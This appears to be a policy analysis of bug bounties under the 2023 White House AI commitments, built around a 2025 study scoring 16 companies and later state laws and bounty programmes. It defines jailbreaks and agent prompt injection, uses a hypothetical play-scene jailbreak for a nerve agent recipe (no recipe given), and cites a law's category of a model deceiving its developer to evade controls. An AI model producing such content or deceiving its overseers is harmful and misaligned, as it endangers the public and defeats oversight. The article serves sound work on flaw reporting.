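# Bug bounties and vulnerability reporting under the 2023 White House AI commitments: what the 2025 Stanford study found

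## What did the companies promise about outside reports of flaws?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on a promise to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. The average score was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

In July 2023, the Biden administration got seven companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments range from testing models before release to watermarking AI-generated images, and commitment 4 covers outside reports of flaws. Researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored the companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn a point.

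### How a bug bounty works

Commitment 4 draws on bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately to the company. Companies have used them in ordinary computer security for decades.

A bug bounty starts with a published scope, which lists the products people may test, the kinds of flaw that earn money, the methods that are off limits (such as knocking the service offline or reading other people's data) and usually a range of payments. Someone who finds a flaw sends in a report with the steps needed to reproduce it, either directly or through a bounty platform such as HackerOne. Staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw, checking that it is in scope and has not already been reported, and rating its severity. Engineers fix the flaw. The company pays more for severe flaws, and normally pays only the first person to report each one. Some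 companies pay as soon as they have confirmed the flaw, and others wait for the fix. The last step is disclosure, when the finder or the company publishes an account of the flaw. Some companies allow publication after a set number of days, and some forbid it without their permission.

A bug bounty's scope determines which flaws qualify for a reward. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw outside that scope may earn nothing, and may have broken the company's terms of use by looking for it.

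A disclosure policy is a company's published rules for reporting flaws. Every bounty program needs one, but many companies have one without paying for reports. These companies give an email address, promise to reply, and may thank the finder by name.

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to see how it fails, but the company picks the testers and decides what they attack and when, often before release. A public bounty is open to anyone who follows the rules and keeps running after the product is out. It is meant to attract people the company doesn't know, who may try things it doesn't expect.

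Bug bounties and vulnerability reporting were first developed for security vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software or infrastructure that let an attacker gain access or data they should not have. For example, a chatbot's website might put a conversation number in the web address and show a stranger's conversation to anyone who changes the number. That bug doesn't involve the AI model, and an engineer can probably fix it the same afternoon.

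A model flaw is unsafe or unintended behaviour of the AI model itself. Suppose the same chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but gives the recipe when a user asks for it as a scene in a play. Nobody has broken into anything, and the servers and accounts work as intended. The request for a scene is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block.

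Jailbreaks fit the bounty process badly. The same prompt may work on one try and fail on the next, so triage staff can't always reproduce the problem. To fix it, the company has to retrain the model or add a filter instead of correcting a faulty line of code, and a slightly reworded prompt may still get through. A bounty written with ordinary software bugs in mind can easily leave jailbreaks out.

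### The wording of commitment 4

The original text of the commitments is in the White House's July 2023 document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Commitment 4 consists of a heading and two sentences.

In the first sentence, the companies accept that AI systems may still have weaknesses and vulnerabilities "even after robust red-teaming". Commitment 1 is entirely about red-teaming, by the companies' own staff and by independent experts, so the companies were acknowledging in advance that this testing could miss flaws.

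In the second sentence, the companies promise rewards only "for systems within scope". A clause near the top of the document defines that scope by how powerful a model is. This scope is unrelated to the one on a bounty programme's scope page.

The rewards are for "the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors". Responsible disclosure means telling the company first and giving it time to fix the flaw before going public. The phrase "unsafe behaviors" matters most for AI because it covers model flaws that involve no security vulnerability, such as producing the nerve agent recipe in the play. At least in this part, commitment 4 is therefore wider than a conventional bug bounty.

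Companies can either set up a new bounty system, contest or prize, or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which is much less work for those that already run one. The commitment mentions unsafe behaviours only in the first option, so a company could arguably add its chatbot to an existing bounty and keep paying only for reports of security vulnerabilities.

The White House's fact sheet for the July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), was worded even more loosely. In it, the companies commit to "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities", with no mention of rewards or unsafe behaviour. The full text calls for some kind of incentive, but a company could satisfy the fact sheet's wording with a disclosure policy and a working email address.

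Much of what a researcher would want to know is missing from the full text too:

- **Deadlines.** There is no date by which a bounty must exist. The nearest thing is a line in the introduction that the companies are making the commitments "immediately".
- **Payment levels.** There is no minimum, so a prize of $50 would count. Nor does a company have to answer a report or fix the flaw.
- **Legal protection.** There is no safe harbour, meaning a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith and within stated rules. A company could offer a bounty and keep terms of use that forbid the testing.
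- **Public proof.** A company doesn't have to show anyone what it has done. Wang and colleagues point out that commitment 6, on public reporting, is the only one of the eight in which the companies agreed to publish such information.

On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote in the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the commitments lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

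### Who signed, and for which models

The companies signed in three rounds.

| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| July 2024 | Apple |

Apple signed the commitments after it had launched its Apple Intelligence product. The White House announced Apple's signing in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

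The wording of commitment 4 stayed the same between the first round and the second, but the scope clause changed. Where the July 2023 commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. The White House listed the frontier models as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

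Suppose Cohere had released a model that was better than its earlier ones but weaker than GPT-4. The September wording would have covered that model, but the July wording would not. The wording probably changed because several companies in the second round were far behind the frontier, and the July clause would have required almost nothing of them.

The September text also gave companies some new room to argue about what they had to do. Under an added sentence, companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI, and the priority of each commitment depends on what a given system can do. It is unclear whether the first seven companies adopted the September wording, or which version Apple signed. Oddly, both versions cover only models more powerful than those that already existed, so read literally, they excluded the chatbots people were using in the summer of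 2023.

### Does the pledge still stand?

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The commitments were promises by companies, separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues note that rescinding it did not undo them.

In both versions, the companies intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called them an "important bridge to government action" when it announced the second round. Three US states have now passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and each law has some provision for reports.

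| Law | In force | Deadline for a company to report a critical safety incident | Where the public can report one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

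At first sight the last column looks like a replacement for commitment 4. It isn't, because of what counts as a critical safety incident. In the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) the term covers four things:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage
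- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe

Only the deception case can apply before anyone is harmed. A researcher who finds the nerve agent jailbreak has no incident to report unless someone uses the recipe. Commitment 4 was supposed to catch flaws before that happened.

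The state channel also sends reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) rather than to the people who could fix the flaw. Cal OES already runs a confidential portal for developers and the public, which it describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It must review reports from companies, but it "may" review those from the public.

California gives outsiders one way to contact the company directly. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". A contact form would seem to be enough, and the developer doesn't have to reply to messages or pay for reports of flaws.

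The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copied both provisions nearly word for word. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was also the first state to require independent safety audits. The audits, which start in 2028, bring in outsiders but are far from an open invitation to report flaws. The developer chooses and hires the auditor, who checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules.

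New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reporting rules, as summarised by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, follow the same pattern. Companies must report incidents to the state, members of the public may also report them, and there is no bounty.

The state laws also apply to fewer companies. California and Illinois count a model as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Wang and colleagues observe that some of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments largely don't develop models.

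The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. Its safety and security chapter has companies report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and its list of security measures includes bug bounties and a channel for third parties to report security problems. Those measures are meant to stop people from breaking in and stealing models, so they cover security vulnerabilities and again leave out the jailbreak in the play. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing is voluntary, so the code is an odd candidate for a "regulation" that would end another voluntary pledge.

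Commitment 4 probably still stands, because none of the three state laws covers its subject. A company could argue that the whole pledge has lapsed, at least for the companies those laws cover, because the expiry clause treats the eight commitments as a set and the state laws now deal with a good part of the list, including risk assessment, the security of model weights and public reporting. The clause doesn't define "substantially" and leaves open whether a state law is enough, and there is no one to rule on the matter. The commitments also carry no penalty for a company that drops its bug bounty, whereas New York can seek up to $1 million from a large developer the first time it fails to report an incident.

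## How did the study score the companies, and which had no channel?

The eight companies that scored zero on commitment 4 were Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Some of them still had a channel for reports. Apple, Cohere and Salesforce were all running bug bounties at the time, but scored zero because those bounties failed the study's tests.

### How the scoring worked

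Wang and colleagues posted the study online in August 2025 and revised it in September. A shorter version came out in October in the proceedings of AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. The researchers borrowed their method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier scorecard of how much AI developers disclose, which Bommasani and Klyman had also worked on.

The study split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the commitments. It scored 16 companies 1 or 0 on each indicator, for 480 scores in total. Public reporting got seven indicators and commitment 4 got two, the fewest of any, so commitment 4 hardly affects a company's overall result. IBM scored zero on it and still got 53.3% overall.

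Wang and colleagues began with each company's own documents, such as blog posts, technical reports, product policies and bounty pages. Then they ran a scripted search on Perplexity, an AI search engine, for each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They searched for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and read the pages Perplexity linked to. They ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They argue that this is fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

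The cut-off of 31 December 2024 gave Apple about five months between signing and scoring, while every other company had at least 15. The evidence for two of the points is Amazon's bounty page and Microsoft's Copilot bounty page, which the researchers visited after the cut-off, in May 2025, according to the reference list. Companies often edit bounty pages, so it's hard to be sure what those two contained in December 2024.

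Two of the authors scored all 480 pairs independently, noting a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they agreed on a score. They attribute the disagreements mostly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to companies' uneven documentation of what they do.

The study calls 75.6% "substantial agreement", which seems a bit generous. The final scores are split almost evenly between ones and zeros, so two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. Correcting for that gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which researchers usually label "moderate". The 75.6% also covers all 30 indicators together, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 32 scores for commitment 4 were in dispute. But the study does include a published reason for every final score,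 so readers can check each one.

### The two tests for commitment 4

The first indicator is "Establish bounties, contests, or prizes". To earn the point, a company needed a programme that met all of these conditions:

- It rewards people for responsibly disclosing model vulnerabilities and safety issues.
- People outside the company can take part.
- It covers the company's flagship model or AI system.
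- The company publishes enough for the public to judge what the programme does and how to join it.
- It is not simply a company-wide bounty.

Each company's flagship was the model or system the researchers judged most prominent or most capable at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Adobe's Firefly Image 3. For companies that mostly don't build models, the researchers picked a product instead, such as Palantir's AIP platform.

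The second indicator, "Include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", is much easier to meet. The company has to extend a bounty it already runs, either to more parts of its flagship model or to new categories of vulnerability. The criterion is as loose as the commitment's own wording, so a company that paid only for security vulnerabilities could earn this point, though it should fail the first indicator.

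Commitment 4 lets a company choose between the two routes. The researchers tested every company on both, so a company that took only one scored 50%.

### Scores for all 16 companies

| Company | New bounty | Existing bounty extended to AI | The study's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Invite-only bounty for model safety issues, expanded to cover universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many requests) |
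| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | New AI bounty; its Copilot bounty follows the terms of existing programmes |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | Launched a bounty for its systems and expanded it to model issues |
| Adobe | 0 | 1 | Existing bounty expanded to Firefly and to Content Credentials, its labels for the origin of images |
| Amazon | 0 | 1 | Existing programme accepts reports on generative AI |
| Google | 0 | 1 | Existing programme expanded to attacks specific to generative AI |
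| Meta | 0 | 1 | Existing privacy and security bounty includes its language models |
| Inflection | 1 | 0 | Closed pilot bounty for security researchers; no earlier bounty to extend |
| Apple | 0 | 0 | Existing bounty covers its cloud computing system but not its AI |
| Cohere | 0 | 0 | Invite-only bounty with too little public information to judge |
| Salesforce | 0 | 0 | Existing bounty not stated to cover its AI |
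| Scale AI | 0 | 0 | Prize was for exam questions, not for reporting weaknesses |
| Palantir | 0 | 0 | No new bounty found; no mention of AI in existing bounties |
| IBM | 0 | 0 | No relevant evidence found |
| Nvidia | 0 | 0 | No relevant evidence found |
| Stability AI | 0 | 0 | No relevant evidence found |

Four companies got the first point and seven got the second.

Anthropic earned both points, or 100%, from a single blog post about its model safety bounty, and OpenAI earned both from the 2023 announcement of its programme. Google also offered money for reports about generative AI, but through a programme it already ran, and the researchers gave it one point, or 50%. This difference has more to do with how a company set up its bounty than with how much an outsider could report.

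OpenAI's full score is the hardest to reconcile with other evidence, because Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) includes an independent researcher's finding that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models.

Microsoft's result also depends on a generous reading of the criterion. The study lists Phi-4, a small language model, as Microsoft's flagship, but the bounty in the table is for Copilot, its AI assistant. The criterion accepts a "flagship model or AI system", so the researchers presumably counted Copilot as the system. That's sensible, since far more people use Copilot than Phi-4.

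Meta's point shows how little the second test requires. Its bounty covered privacy and security issues and happened to include its language models. The study's one-line reason for awarding the point doesn't mention unsafe behaviour.

### The eight zeros

Five of the zeros went to companies that had a bounty or a prize of some sort, or at least appeared to.

**Apple** had extended its bug bounty to Private Cloud Compute, the servers it built to process AI requests privately. Wang and colleagues decided that this covered the computing system and not the AI. Because the bounty applied to security vulnerabilities and not model flaws, someone could expect a reward for breaking into the servers and reading users' requests, but not for getting Apple's model to produce the nerve agent recipe. A more lenient scorer might have given Apple the second point, since the servers exist to run the AI and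 Meta got its point for a privacy and security bounty.

**Cohere**'s disclosure policy described an invite-only bounty run with Bugcrowd, a bounty platform. The researchers found too little public information to tell what the bounty did, and gave no point. Cohere was hardly hostile to outside testing. Elsewhere in the study, it earned a point for AI safety research partly because it allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks". (An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.)

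Cohere's zero is also hard to reconcile with Inflection's point. Inflection invited security researchers to a closed pilot, and Cohere presumably did the same for its invite-only programme. The criteria require enough public detail to judge the programme and how to join it, but the one-sentence reason given for Inflection's point covers neither. Inflection's policy document may have said more. Anthropic's bounty was also invite-only, but Anthropic had published a post explaining its purpose.

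**Salesforce** is the only company whose own account of this commitment the researchers openly dispute. In a September 2024 update on its White House commitments, Salesforce listed "incentivizing third-party discovery" among its achievements. It said it had invested more than $18.9 million in its bug bounty, which covers cybersecurity threats "across our technology offerings". It also said users can report vulnerabilities through a feedback feature in its Einstein Trust Layer, a set of safeguards around its AI products.

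Wang and colleagues replied that Salesforce hadn't said the bounty covered its AI systems, so they gave it neither point. That's a fair reading of the update. "Technology offerings" might include the AI products, but someone would want to be certain before spending a week attacking one. The feedback feature is a channel for reports, but Salesforce doesn't mention a reward for using it.

Salesforce scored zero even though it had run a bounty on model flaws. The study's source for that score is a company blog post by Cha, Lugo and Tan. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products* describes a contest to find problems in Agentforce for Developers, an AI coding tool. Salesforce offered a cash prize for the best submission, judged on bias, safety and privacy. Some entrants examined whether the tool might favour attributes such as gender when it wrote code to predict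 what customers would buy, a kind of unsafe behaviour that conventional bounties leave out.

But only employees could enter the contest, and the winner was a Salesforce security engineer. Salesforce also hired an outside vendor to test the same tool with adversarial prompts, but that is red-teaming, which comes under commitment 1. Commitment 4 is about outsiders, so Salesforce's score is still zero, even though the contest covered model flaws better than some of the bounties that earned points. Salesforce later said that its bounty hunters also test for AI bias and risky behaviour.

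**Scale AI**, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers, had offered a prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, a call for extremely hard questions to use in testing AI models. The researchers decided that this didn't count as a "contest or prize" because it paid people for difficult questions, not for disclosing weaknesses. This seems right, because although a question that a model gets wrong exposes a limitation of sorts, nobody needs to report it privately and wait for a fix.

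**Palantir** is a borderline case. The researchers found no new bounty, and for the second indicator they wrote that its "existing bug bounties" did not mention AI. That suggests Palantir already had at least one bounty for ordinary software.

For the remaining companies, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, the entry under both indicators is "No relevant evidence found". This is the closest the study comes to identifying companies with no channel. But the researchers were looking for bounties, so a company with a security email address and a policy of answering every report would score zero, the same as a company with no contact details at all.

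In a newer survey, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2026) looked for vulnerability reporting channels, paid or unpaid, at 264 AI vendors. They found that 64% had one and roughly a third had none. Only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities, which in the survey include jailbreaks, data poisoning and prompt injection (text planted in material an AI system reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions). Far more had a channel but left it unclear whether researchers could use it to report a jailbreak. Piao and colleagues sort these policies into those that exclude AI vulnerabilities and those that don't mention them. Salesforce's bounty, as Wang and colleagues read it, would belong in the second group.

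### How low is 34.4%?

The average score for commitment 4 was 34.4%. Three companies earned two points and five earned one, for a total of 11 out of a possible 32. Each point adds about three percentage points to the average, so it would have been 37.5% if the researchers had accepted Salesforce's claim under the second indicator.

The mean score across all 30 indicators was 53.3%, according to the results section of the conference paper by Wang and colleagues. Among the commitments they singled out, only model-weight security, at 22.9%, scored lower than commitment 4. The paper's abstract gives 17% for model-weight security. The difference comes from Palantir, which automatically got all three points for that commitment because the researchers didn't consider it a frontier developer. The total is 11 out of 48 with those points and 8 out of 48 without them.

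Automatic points make commitment 4 look slightly worse than it should by comparison. Companies whose flagship models don't produce images or audio got full marks for watermarking them, which raised that commitment's average to 92.2%. No company got automatic points on commitment 4. Removing all automatic points from the company tables lowers the overall mean to about 49%, which is still well above the average for commitment 4.

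Two other commitments scored about as low as commitment 4, though. By a count of the same tables, red-teaming and the commitment on society's greatest challenges each earned 17 of 48 points (35.4%), and one more point would have put commitment 4 above both.

All seven companies that signed in July 2023 earned at least one point, for a total of 10 out of 14. The nine that signed later earned only one point out of 18, which went to Adobe. The gap in overall scores was smaller: the first seven averaged 69.0%, and the eight companies in the second round averaged 44.6%. The first group's extra time probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because the second round had over 15 months to set up a bounty and publish the rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business.

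Another possible reason is that the study relied on companies' own documents, which favours the companies that write the most. The researchers name eight companies that had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments: the first seven and Salesforce. Seven of those eight scored on commitment 4, compared with only Adobe among the other eight. However, companies that do more may well write more about it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's page as a good example because it lists each of its commitments next to what the company has done about it.

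The researchers found the low score on commitment 4 "especially surprising". A company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights, since the details could help a thief, but it would normally want as many people as possible to know about its bounty. If the researchers couldn't find a bounty after searching the company's website, the people it was meant for would probably have struggled too.

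This makes a zero on commitment 4 better evidence than a zero on model-weight security, at least for bounties open to the public. It is weaker evidence about invite-only programmes, which a company can run by emailing a few dozen researchers without putting up a page. Two of the four companies that earned the point for a new bounty had invite-only programmes, so IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI could also have had one without the study's researchers finding it.

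## Does a low score mean a broken promise?

A score of 50% doesn't mean a broken promise, because companies could meet Commitment 4 in either of two ways, and all eight that scored above zero had done at least one. The eight zeros are harder to judge. Some of those companies had bounties that arguably covered their AI, and several may have had no AI system that the promise applied to. The strongest case for a broken promise is against IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, which released new models after signing and had no reward for outsiders that the researchers could find.

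### One route was enough

Wang and colleagues scored each route separately, even though either was enough to keep the promise. When they quote the commitment for the second indicator, they leave out the "or" between the two routes, so it reads "They commit to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs".

The researchers treated other choices in the commitments differently. Commitment 2 is to "establish or join" a forum on safety standards, and all 16 companies earned that point by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, without having to establish a forum as well. For AI-generated images and audio, the criteria allow "provenance and/or watermarking". The same approach to commitment 4 would give full marks for either option.

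| Signed | Companies | Took at least one route | Took both | Study's average | Average if either route earns full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 71% | 100% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6% | 13% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 16 | 8 | 3 | 34% | 50% |

The overall average rises to 50%, but the gap between the first seven companies and the later signatories widens. All seven had done enough, and Adobe was the only later signatory that had. The study's scoring therefore makes the first seven look worse than they should but has little effect on how the rest look.

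The scoring especially disadvantages Inflection, which had no bounty to extend. Inflection started a new one, which satisfied the first route, but it still couldn't score more than 50%. To get full marks, it would have had to launch a bounty and then expand it within about 17 months of signing.

Wang and colleagues don't explain in either the full paper or the conference version why each route gets its own point. They defend their criteria in general terms, saying that these reflect their interpretation of the goals behind the commitments, "while remaining grounded in their language and scope". A company that only adds a chatbot to its security bounty has done less towards those goals than one that also pays for jailbreaks.

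That would justify a half mark if the score measured how much each company had done. But the paper's title is about whether companies kept their word, and a half mark is a misleading measure of that. To their credit, the researchers admit that yes-or-no indicators are "potentially reductive" and published every score so that others could recombine them, as in the last column of the table.

### Are the points themselves right?

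Reviewers had noticed problems with commitment 4 before the study came out. In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on outside reporting. They say their own findings largely agree.

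In a review of individual companies published the same year, Transformer reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had technically met the commitment with bounties that excluded jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that the commitment was so vague that even a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies".

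That fits the study's scores for Google and Meta, which earned only the easier point. It doesn't fit Microsoft's 100%, because the first indicator is for programmes that reward reports of "model vulnerabilities and safety issues". Microsoft may deserve the point, since a bounty could cover some model flaws and still exclude jailbreaks. But the study's only reason for awarding it is that Microsoft "launched a new AI bug bounty program".

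Microsoft's second point is odd too. The researchers awarded it because the Copilot bounty follows the terms of Microsoft's existing programmes. Using the same terms doesn't extend an existing programme, and the Copilot bounty sounds more like another new one.

OpenAI's 100% looks the least well supported. The study says OpenAI "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues", but it cites the post that first announced the bounty, which is strange evidence of an expansion. Anthropic also earned both points from one post, but that post was about expanding a bounty it already ran, so it could reasonably support both.

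Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models, and OpenAI's own later account suggests the same. OpenAI gave that account by email to New York University researchers preparing the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The researchers asked companies about the White House commitments and a separate pledge on elections. When rating companies on the elections pledge, they took the companies' claims as truthful without checking them, so the emails are best read as each company's case for itself.

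In the collection that opens with Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025), OpenAI's entry for commitment 4 describes a bounty for "vulnerabilities in our systems". It separately lists work on a way for AI labs to warn each other about dangerous capabilities. If the bounty had covered unsafe model behaviour, this entry would have been the obvious place to mention it. OpenAI has since opened a separate bounty for safety issues, which also suggests that the first one didn't cover them.

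Without its first point, OpenAI's score would drop to 50% and the overall average to 31%. OpenAI would still have a good case that it met the commitment by the second route, because its bounty opened in April 2023, before the company signed in July, and covered its AI products.

The emails also bear on two smaller scores. Inflection said its bounty "initially focused on traditional systems and platform vulnerabilities", which seems inconsistent with a point for rewarding reports of model flaws. But it also said the scope "explicitly includes AI-related features and services". So by January 2025 it could have claimed the second point instead of the first, and its total would have been the same.

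Amazon's only point relies on a bounty page that the study's researchers read after the cut-off. The point is probably right, because Schrantz wrote in January 2025, less than a month after the cut-off, that Amazon encouraged researchers to report security vulnerabilities, "including in our AI technologies".

All these doubts could lower the 34.4% average, but each of the eight companies can still reasonably claim to have at least one route, so the count of eight is more reliable than the average.

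The commitment is easy to meet, though. Going by the study's reasons and Transformer's reporting, Anthropic is the only signatory that clearly paid outsiders for jailbreaks before 2025. The others could still say they had kept the promise, because the commitment mentions unsafe behaviours only in the first route.

### What a zero can show

Wang and colleagues accept that a company that scored zero could have kept the promise without saying so. They also say their collection of sources isn't exhaustive, partly because companies take documents down or bury them several layers deep.

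That excuse only really works for an invite-only bounty, though. The companies promised to "incent" reports, and a bounty open to everyone can't motivate people who have never heard of it.

Palantir has the best case against its score of zero. In its email, from the same collection as Schrantz's, it said that it started a bug bounty in 2019 and expanded it in 2020, and that the programme covers "the full range of Palantir's infrastructure and software". If that includes AIP, its AI platform, Palantir already had a bounty that covered an AI system, which is all the second route requires.

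As with Salesforce's "technology offerings", the dispute is over whether a bounty has to name the company's AI products. Naming them would help researchers, but the commitment doesn't require it.

Counting the four arguable cases (Palantir, Apple, Cohere and Salesforce) would bring the number of companies that kept the promise to 12.

If Palantir is right, it kept its promise without changing anything, since its bounty had reached its full scope more than three years before it signed. OpenAI's bounty also predated the commitments, but only by three months. Scoring a point on this part of the study therefore doesn't show that signing had any effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such promises publish a report after six months, partly to show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

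Stability AI's reply makes its zero look more deserved. Under security, the company described hiring its first chief information security officer, running a programme to manage vulnerabilities and working with a US government cybersecurity agency. It also pointed to a web page for reporting misuse of its products. It didn't mention a bounty, contest or prize, although the researchers had given it an opportunity to do so by asking companies to go through the commitments by number. But Stability AI answered by theme and may have left things out.

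Nvidia's zero doesn't mean that it ignored outsiders. In February 2024, a reviewer examined companies' channels for reporting security vulnerabilities and model flaws, and sent test reports through them. Only Google and Nvidia got perfect scores, and Nvidia's contact point for model flaws was exceptionally clear. Most companies did badly. The reviewer found every company's press contact within minutes, but just listing an email address for reports and answering messages would have put a company in the top five.

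Nvidia got full marks for its reporting channel and zero for commitment 4. Both scores can be right, because the February review mainly covered whether reports got through, while commitment 4 is about rewarding them. Someone who found the nerve agent jailbreak in an Nvidia model would have known where to send it but had no reason to expect payment. The gap between Google's perfect score in the review and its 50% in the study is harder to explain without the two-route problem, because the reviewer noted that Google paid for reports of model flaws.

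For IBM, there is only the study's "No relevant evidence found".

### Which companies had a system in scope?

A company could also have scored zero because the promise didn't yet apply to any of its models. Under the September 2023 wording, the commitments covered models more powerful than the best one the company already had.

This excuse doesn't apply to IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI. The study lists their flagships as Granite 3.0, Nemotron-4 340B and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and its sources for all three date from 2024. Each was presumably better than what the company had when it signed. The same is true of Cohere's Command R+.

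The other four have more of a case:

- **Apple** had already launched Apple Intelligence when it signed, and the study lists the models behind that product as its flagship. Unless Apple released a more powerful model in the following five months, it had nothing in scope. The July 2023 wording would have been even more generous to Apple, since it covered only models that beat the likes of GPT-4.
- **Salesforce**'s listed flagship is XGen, and the technical report that the study cites for it dates from 2023. If the model was out before Salesforce signed that September, the promise didn't cover it.
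- **Palantir** and **Scale AI** mostly don't build models. Palantir said in its email that most of the commitments were designed for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models), which isn't its main business.

Wang and colleagues accepted that argument for Palantir on model-weight security and gave the company full marks there, but they didn't apply it to commitment 4. They made no such allowance for Scale AI on either commitment.

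There is good reason to treat the two commitments differently. A company without its own model has no weights to steal, but a product built on someone else's model can still have flaws, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, that an outsider could find and report. A bounty for AIP would be useful regardless of who made the underlying model.

The scope clause covers only models, though, so Palantir could say that it never had to offer a bounty for AIP at all.

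## What flaws can outsiders report, and on what terms?

Outsiders can now earn money for reporting several kinds of model flaw that few companies paid for in 2024. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards, but only to people who pass its vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Someone outside such a programme who happens to find the nerve agent jailbreak will probably earn nothing, and may struggle to find a suitable place to report it.

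A programme's value to a researcher depends on which flaws it covers, who may take part, what the company pays, and what legal protection and publication rights it offers.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It runs alongside the company's older security bounty, and staff can move reports between the two.

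Much of the scope covers AI agents, which browse websites, run code or handle email for a user. The main category is prompt injection that makes someone else's agent leak private information or do something harmful. OpenAI also accepts reports of models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning and of ways to evade account bans or bot controls, and these reports protect the company at least as much as the public.

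A prompt injection has to work at least 50% of the time to qualify. The threshold makes triage easier, but it is high for this kind of attack. An injection that works 20% of the time wouldn't qualify, even though it would hijack about 200 of the 1,000 agents that visit a web page containing it.

The top payment is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To get it, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible issue with clear steps for fixing it, and OpenAI decides the amount. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that any "victim" account must be a test account the researcher owns, and that OpenAI won't pay for suggestions for general product improvements.

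Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI's examples are mild, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat something a search engine would find easily. The nerve agent recipe is worse. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix, but the recipe probably wouldn't qualify, because it would mostly endanger people other than the user and a reworded prompt might get past the fix.

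### Who pays for jailbreaks?

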